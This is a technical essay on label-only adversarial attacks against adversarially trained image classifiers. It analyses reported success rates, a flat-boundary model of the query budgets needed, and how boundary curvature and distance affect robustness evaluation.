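Shukla and colleagues tested no adversarially trained network, so their results don't show how well the Bayesian attack works on one. The ARS-OPT paper plots ℓ2 results for adversarially trained ImageNet networks and reports that its methods performed best. One of those methods is guided by a substitute network, which was also adversarially trained in these tests, so the claim doesn't establish how much momentum alone contributes.

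Liu and colleagues ran DPAttack with up to 1,000 queries on two adversarially trained networks. The table below compares it with RayS and ADBA.

| Network | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, block size chosen per image | DPAttack, fixed block size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 20.5% | 20.0% | 21.0% | 22.5% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50, limit 0.05 | 44.5% | 45.0% | 48.5% | 50.5% |

After six years of improvement on RayS, attacks succeed on one to four more images out of 200 on CIFAR-10, and eight to twelve more on ImageNet. Even the largest gap, twelve images or six percentage points, could be due to chance unless the attacks ran on the same 200 images and had different outcomes on at most 36 of them.

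They may not have shared the same images. In the CLIP test, RayS's success rate fell from 96.5% to 95.5% when its budget rose from 30,000 to 40,000 queries. RayS is deterministic, so a larger budget cannot lower its success rate if the images and settings stay the same.

Changing the perturbation limit affects the success rate much more than changing the attack does. As the limit increases from 0.03 to 0.10, DPAttack's success rate on the WideResNet-50 rises from 27% to 86.5%, while its lead over ADBA is never more than 3.5 points, and the two attacks tie at 0.08. The smallest of these limits is nearly twice the usual 4/255, so at the usual limit DPAttack would succeed on at most 27% of the images with 1,000 queries.

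A larger budget may not help much either. The ablation test with 500 queries gave success rates of 45.0% for ADBA's method and 50.5% for DPAttack with a fixed block size, the same as in the main test with 1,000. Either the second 500 queries produced no further successes, or one of the two budgets is mislabelled. Results at 10,000 queries would show whether the success rate really levels off so early, but Liu and colleagues report none for these networks.

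The attacks give similar results, but they may still have missed many errors. Liu and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 network from RobustBench but identify it only as an adversarially trained WideResNet, so readers cannot look up its white-box accuracy. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, AutoAttack succeeds on 21% of correctly classified images for RobustBench's current leader and 49% for the Madry network. If the test used a limit of 0.05, as the paper's other CIFAR-10 tests did, both white-box figures would be higher. DPAttack's 21% could then be fairly close to the white-box figure or less than half of it.

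## Why the same budget achieves less against an adversarially trained network

With 1,000 label queries, DPAttack broke 97% of the images on a standard CIFAR-10 network and 21% on an adversarially trained one. Some of that difference is real robustness, since for many images the second network makes no error within the perturbation limit. The rest comes from errors that exist but take more queries to find. A simple geometric model suggests that adversarial training makes them harder to find by pushing the nearest errors out towards the limit, where an attack needs a much more accurate direction to hit one.

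### How accurate the direction has to be

Suppose that the decision boundary near an image x is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance r. The shortest route to it runs along its normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A hard-label attacker has to estimate the normal from predicted labels, and the estimate points somewhat to one side. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the two. A straight line from x in the estimated direction meets the boundary at distance r/c, so the attack succeeds within the limit ε only if

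r ≤ cε

*A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) describes qFool, an attack that works in nearly this way. It adds random noise to the image until the label changes, estimates the normal at that boundary point from the labels of small probes, and then searches from the original image along the estimated direction until it reaches the boundary again. It repeats the estimate and the search from each new boundary point. The method relies on the boundary being flat enough for the normal to be almost the same at the old and new points. For targeted attacks, qFool uses a different search because the boundary is too far away to treat as flat.

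HopSkipJump's estimate from B random probes has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + πd/(2B)), as derived earlier. Solving for B gives the number of probes that a given cosine requires:

B = (πd/2) · c²/(1 − c²)

An image at distance r needs c = r/ε. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, where πd/2 is about 4,800, at the usual limit of 0.5.

| Distance r to the boundary | Cosine needed | Probes needed |
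|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 300 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 920 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 2,700 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 8,600 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 20,600 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 117,000 |

Every image in the table is vulnerable. An attack with 1,000 probes reaches a cosine of 0.41, so it finds errors up to a distance of 0.21. It succeeds on the image at 0.12 but misses the one at 0.40, which is then wrongly counted as robust. The number of probes needed rises without limit as an image's distance r approaches ε, because only the exact normal leads to an error at that distance.

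### Where the images lie

In this model, an attack with B probes at the limit ε gives the true robust accuracy for the smaller limit cε. It therefore overestimates robust accuracy at ε by the share of images whose distance to the decision boundary is between cε and ε.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured such distances with a white-box optimiser in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two 50-layer ResNets, one standard and one adversarially trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. Both networks classify all 100 images correctly. The counts below follow from the accuracies they report at each distance.

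| ℓ2 distance to the nearest error found | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 46 images | 5 images |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 52 | 7 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 32 |
| Over 1 | 0 | 40 |

On the adversarially trained network, 28 images have an error within 0.5, and 16 of these errors lie in the outer half of the permitted range. On the standard network, all but two of the errors lie in the inner half.

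About 1,600 probes give a cosine of 0.5, enough for errors up to 0.25. The model then predicts that the attack breaks 98 of the 100 vulnerable images on the standard network but only 12 of the 28 on the adversarially trained one. Measured robust accuracy, scaled to each network's clean accuracy as Paiton and colleagues do, would be 2% for the standard network and 80% for the adversarially trained one. The white-box figures are 0% and 65%, so the attack overstates robust accuracy by 2 points for the standard network and 15 for the adversarially trained one.

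This reverses with a much smaller budget of 200 probes, where the attack reaches only 0.1 and the overstatement is 51 points on the standard network and 21 on the adversarially trained one. With so few probes, the attack misses even errors that are very close to the image, and the standard network has far more of those.

If the perturbation limit doubles to 1.0, many more of the adversarially trained network's images lie just inside it. About 320 probes would then leave that network with 80% accuracy, 44 points above its white-box figure, while the standard network's accuracy would be only 2 points above its own white-box figure.

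Reaching the same cosine on ImageNet takes 49 times as many probes. An image at two-thirds of the limit needs about 189,000 probes, compared with 3,900 on CIFAR-10.

### What the model leaves out

The model estimates the boundary's normal once, while real attacks take many steps. On a flat boundary, this should give the real attacks little advantage, because the normal is the same everywhere and pooling all the random probes gives as good an estimate as spreading them over many steps. HopSkipJump's results roughly fit this. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet of Chen and colleagues, its median distance was 0.13 after 20,000 queries. Taking that as r, the model gives 0.31 for 1,000 probes and 0.18 for 5,000, while HopSkipJump reached 0.56 and 0.21. The gap is larger at the smaller budget, where HopSkipJump is still moving in from a distant starting point and spends some of its queries on binary searches.

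Attacks that search only coarse patterns need fewer probes, because d becomes the number of patterns, but they can estimate only the part of the normal that those patterns can represent. If this part has half the normal's length, c can never exceed 0.5, and the attack cannot reach errors farther away than half the limit, whatever its budget. Such an attack would miss 2 of the 100 vulnerable images on Paiton and colleagues' standard network and 16 of the 28 on their adversarially trained one. This could partly explain why a smaller search space helps less against adversarially trained networks.

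The numbers also apply only to ℓ2, whereas most of the earlier results for adversarially trained networks are in ℓ∞. Suppose an ℓ∞ attack moves every colour value up or down by the limit ε, and let p be the share of the gradient's total absolute size that belongs to values moved in the right direction. On a flat boundary at ℓ∞ distance r, the attack succeeds if r ≤ (2p − 1)ε. To reach an error at 24% of the limit, the attack needs p to be at least 62%, and at 80% of the limit it needs at least 90%. Finding errors near the limit therefore again requires a more accurate search, although the cosine formula no longer gives the budget required.

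The assumption of a flat boundary is harder to judge, because adversarial training changes the boundary's shape as well as its distance.

### Adversarial training flattens the boundary

The curvature of a boundary at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits it there, so a flat boundary has zero curvature. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) trained an existing CIFAR-10 network for 20 more passes over the data, this time on adversarial images. Afterwards, both the loss and the decision boundary curved much less around test images.

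Gradient attacks needed fewer steps after the extra training. At an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under a one-step attack and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. Afterward, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call such networks "easier to fool", meaning that simple attacks do as well as complex ones.

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword*, found the same with DeepFool on ImageNet. DeepFool took a median of four iterations on a standard ResNet-50 and two on an adversarially trained one, but its changes to the images were 17 times as large on the adversarially trained network.

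A gradient attack computes the normal to the boundary directly, so it needs extra steps when the boundary curves and the normal changes along the way, but not merely because the boundary is further away. A label-only attack has to estimate the normal, and its estimate is less accurate when the boundary is further away, so distance adds to the queries it needs. An adversarially trained network can therefore take fewer steps to attack with gradients than a standard network, but more queries to attack with labels alone.

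Curvature and distance are also linked. Approximate the loss near an image by a quadratic with gradient g and largest curvature ν, and let m be how far the loss must rise before the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that the nearest error is then at least this far away:

(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νm/‖g‖²) − 1 )

When ‖g‖ = m = 1, this is 0.5 for ν = 4 and approaches 1 as the loss becomes flat. They also trained a network on clean images with a penalty on the curvature of the loss. Its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 36.3%, compared with 0.0% for normal training and 43.7% for adversarial training. Flattening the loss evidently moves the boundary farther away, so it is hard to vary either the curvature or the distance to the boundary while holding the other fixed.

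### Measuring curvature from labels

Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated the curvature of decision boundaries using label queries alone. The method extends CGBA, an attack that moves from one boundary point to the next along a semicircle:

1. Estimate the normal at the current boundary point from the labels of random probes. Together with the line back to the original image, it defines a plane.
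2. Search along a semicircle in this plane for a second boundary point.
3. Assume that the boundary between the two points is an arc of a circle. Each possible curvature puts the arc's closest point to the original image in a different place, and these places form a curve.
4. Search along that curve for the point where the label changes. Its position gives the curvature.

The calculation treats the current distance from the original image as 1, so the result appears to be the curvature multiplied by that distance. A value of 0.1 means the circle's radius is ten times the distance. Sun reports logarithms, which must be natural because the method discards curvatures above 1,000, whose base-10 logarithm is 3, and some of the averages exceed 3.

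Sun compared standard and adversarially trained networks of the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives the average log-curvature in the nearest and farthest of five distance bands.

| Networks | Nearest band | Farthest band |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance | 1 to 2 | 5 to 6 |
| Standard | −0.63 | 1.43 |
| Three trained against ℓ2 changes | −3.32 to −1.75 | −2.39 to −1.37 |
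| Four trained against ℓ∞ changes | −3.03 to −1.64 | −1.53 to −0.74 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 distance | 30 to 40 | 70 to 80 |
| Standard | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| Three trained against ℓ∞ changes | 0.17 to 0.80 | 2.10 to 2.36 |

In the nearest CIFAR-10 band, the fitted circle's radius is about twice the current distance on the standard network and 5 to 28 times that distance on the adversarially trained ones. The standard network has the most curved boundary in every band. Sun also concludes that more robust networks have less curved boundaries, but the evidence is weaker, because the most robust of the three ℓ2-trained networks has a more curved boundary than the second most robust in all five bands.

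These results provide little evidence about the distances that matter for robust accuracy, because the bands start at twice the usual limit on CIFAR-10 and ten times on ImageNet. The attacks were targeted and used 100 pairs of images. Sun also ran more iterations on the adversarially trained networks, 30 instead of 20 on CIFAR-10 and 60 instead of 40 on ImageNet, to allow for slower progress.

The estimates may also be unstable. A separate test on the standard CIFAR-10 network gives average log-curvatures of 1.49 to 1.79 at distances of 1 to 2, where the main results give −0.63. This gap is about as large as the one between standard and adversarially trained networks.

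For untargeted attacks, Sun measured only standard networks, and their boundaries were much flatter. On CIFAR-10, the log-curvature was −2.38 at distances below 1, which corresponds to a radius about 11 times the distance, so the flat model may be a fair approximation for untargeted attacks there, even on a standard network. On ImageNet, at distances below 10, the radius was only about twice the distance.

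### How a flatter boundary helps the attacker

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the bias of HopSkipJump's direction estimate, which is the error that would remain with unlimited probes. Let S be the margin defined earlier, h the radius of the probes, and L a limit on how quickly the gradient of S changes from point to point. Their Theorem 2 states that the cosine between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

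1 − (9/8) · ( L·h·d / ‖∇S‖ )²

HopSkipJump sets h to D/d, where D is the current distance from the original image. The dimension then cancels, leaving

1 − (9/8) · ( D·L / ‖∇S‖ )²

The boundary's curvature is at most L/‖∇S‖, and this guarantee depends on that limit multiplied by the distance to the boundary. If the product is 0.5, the cosine is at least 0.72, and if it is 0.1, the cosine is at least 0.99. A smoother boundary therefore gives the attacker a better guarantee, but if the boundary is twice as far away, the curvature limit must be half as large to give the same guarantee.

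Adversarial training produces flatter boundaries, which should make label-only attacks easier, yet these attacks break far fewer images. The flat-boundary model can explain this, since an attack needs more queries when the boundary is farther from the image, even if its estimate is unbiased.

Reducing the bias probably helps little in any case. With 1,000 probes on CIFAR-10, random noise alone limits the cosine to 0.41. The probes are also so close to the boundary point that the boundary's curvature barely affects them. At radius h, a boundary of curvature κ deviates from a flat one by about κh²/2, while a typical probe moves h/√d along the normal. At a distance of 0.5 and a curvature of 10, this deviation is less than 5% of the probe's movement along the normal.

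Curvature matters more for the long search that follows the estimate. Suppose the errors near an image fill a ball of radius R whose surface lies at distance r. A straight line from the image, at a cosine of 0.41 to the direction of the nearest error, misses the ball unless R is at least ten times r. The same line would reach a flat boundary at a distance of 2.4r. Paiton and colleagues found that standard networks' boundaries near images tend to bend away from the image (negative mean curvature, in their convention). If that holds in the planes that attacks search, an inaccurate direction hinders an attack on a standard network more than the flat model predicts. Paiton and colleagues also found that the two kinds of network differ less in random directions than in the directions of the nearest errors, so the advantage to an attack that probes at random may be modest.

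### Distance or shape

The best evidence that a flat boundary helps an attacker comes from a comparison of two label-only attacks. Rahmati and colleagues ran HopSkipJump and GeoDA, which explicitly assumes a nearly flat boundary, on 300 ImageNet images. On the standard ResNet-50, the two attacks found changes of almost the same size. On the adversarially trained one, GeoDA's changes were much smaller than HopSkipJump's for the same number of queries. A more distant boundary alone does not explain why GeoDA improved relative to HopSkipJump. However, all three researchers had also helped design GeoDA.

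They also define a robustness gain, which is the size of the change needed on the adversarially trained network divided by the size needed on the standard one. The gain was about 17 under DeepFool. It was lower under label-only attacks and rose with the number of queries. In the flat model, the distance the attack finds is r/c on both networks, so the gain would be about 17 at every query budget.

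Rahmati and colleagues interpret the lower gain as a sign that label-only attacks exploit flatness. But on both networks these attacks start far from the original image, and the distances they find early in a run mostly reflect that starting point. The gain would then start low and rise regardless of the boundary's shape.

*RoBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for a similar comparison on 1,000 ImageNet images. It reports the size of change that halves a network's accuracy under a white-box attack and under SurFree, a label-only attack given 5,000 queries. The table converts these figures to ℓ2 distances for pixel values between 0 and 1.

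| Network | White-box | Labels only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.15 | 4.2 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 3.9 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| EfficientNet, standard | 0.26 | 5.4 | 21 |
| EfficientNet, trained partly on adversarial images | 0.47 | 6.6 | 14 |

The ratio of SurFree's distance to the white-box distance was much lower on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on the standard network. If the boundaries were flat, this ratio would depend on the query budget and not on the network. SurFree still needed a change more than three times as large on the adversarially trained network, because the boundary was about 26 times as far away. This suggests that label-only attacks break fewer images on such networks because the boundary is farther away.

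However, rounding weakens the comparison. Maho and colleagues round every image to whole colour steps, which erases any change of less than half a step per value. This hampers attacks that spread small changes over the whole image, especially on standard networks, where smaller changes are enough to cause an error. Maho and colleagues also contradict themselves about what their figures measure. In their results, they take the label-only figure as a measure of the boundary's complexity and the white-box figure as a measure of its distance, but in their conclusion they swap the two.

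A cleaner test would compare images that are equally far from the decision boundary. An evaluator could estimate this distance, r, for each image with white-box attacks, pair images on the two networks with nearly equal r, and run the same label-only attack on both from equally distant starting points. If both groups needed the same number of queries, distance would explain all the extra queries that the adversarially trained network usually requires. If that network's images needed fewer, its flatter boundary would be making the attack easier. If they needed more, something other than distance would be making it harder.

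The evaluator could also use the network's gradients to check the cosine of each estimate, and measure the distance along a line with that cosine to the point where the label changes. A distance longer or shorter than r/c would show the effect of curvature directly. The distances overlap enough for such pairs to exist. In Paiton and colleagues' sample, 7% of the adversarially trained network's images had their nearest error at a distance between 0.1 and 0.25, which would be roughly 600 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set.
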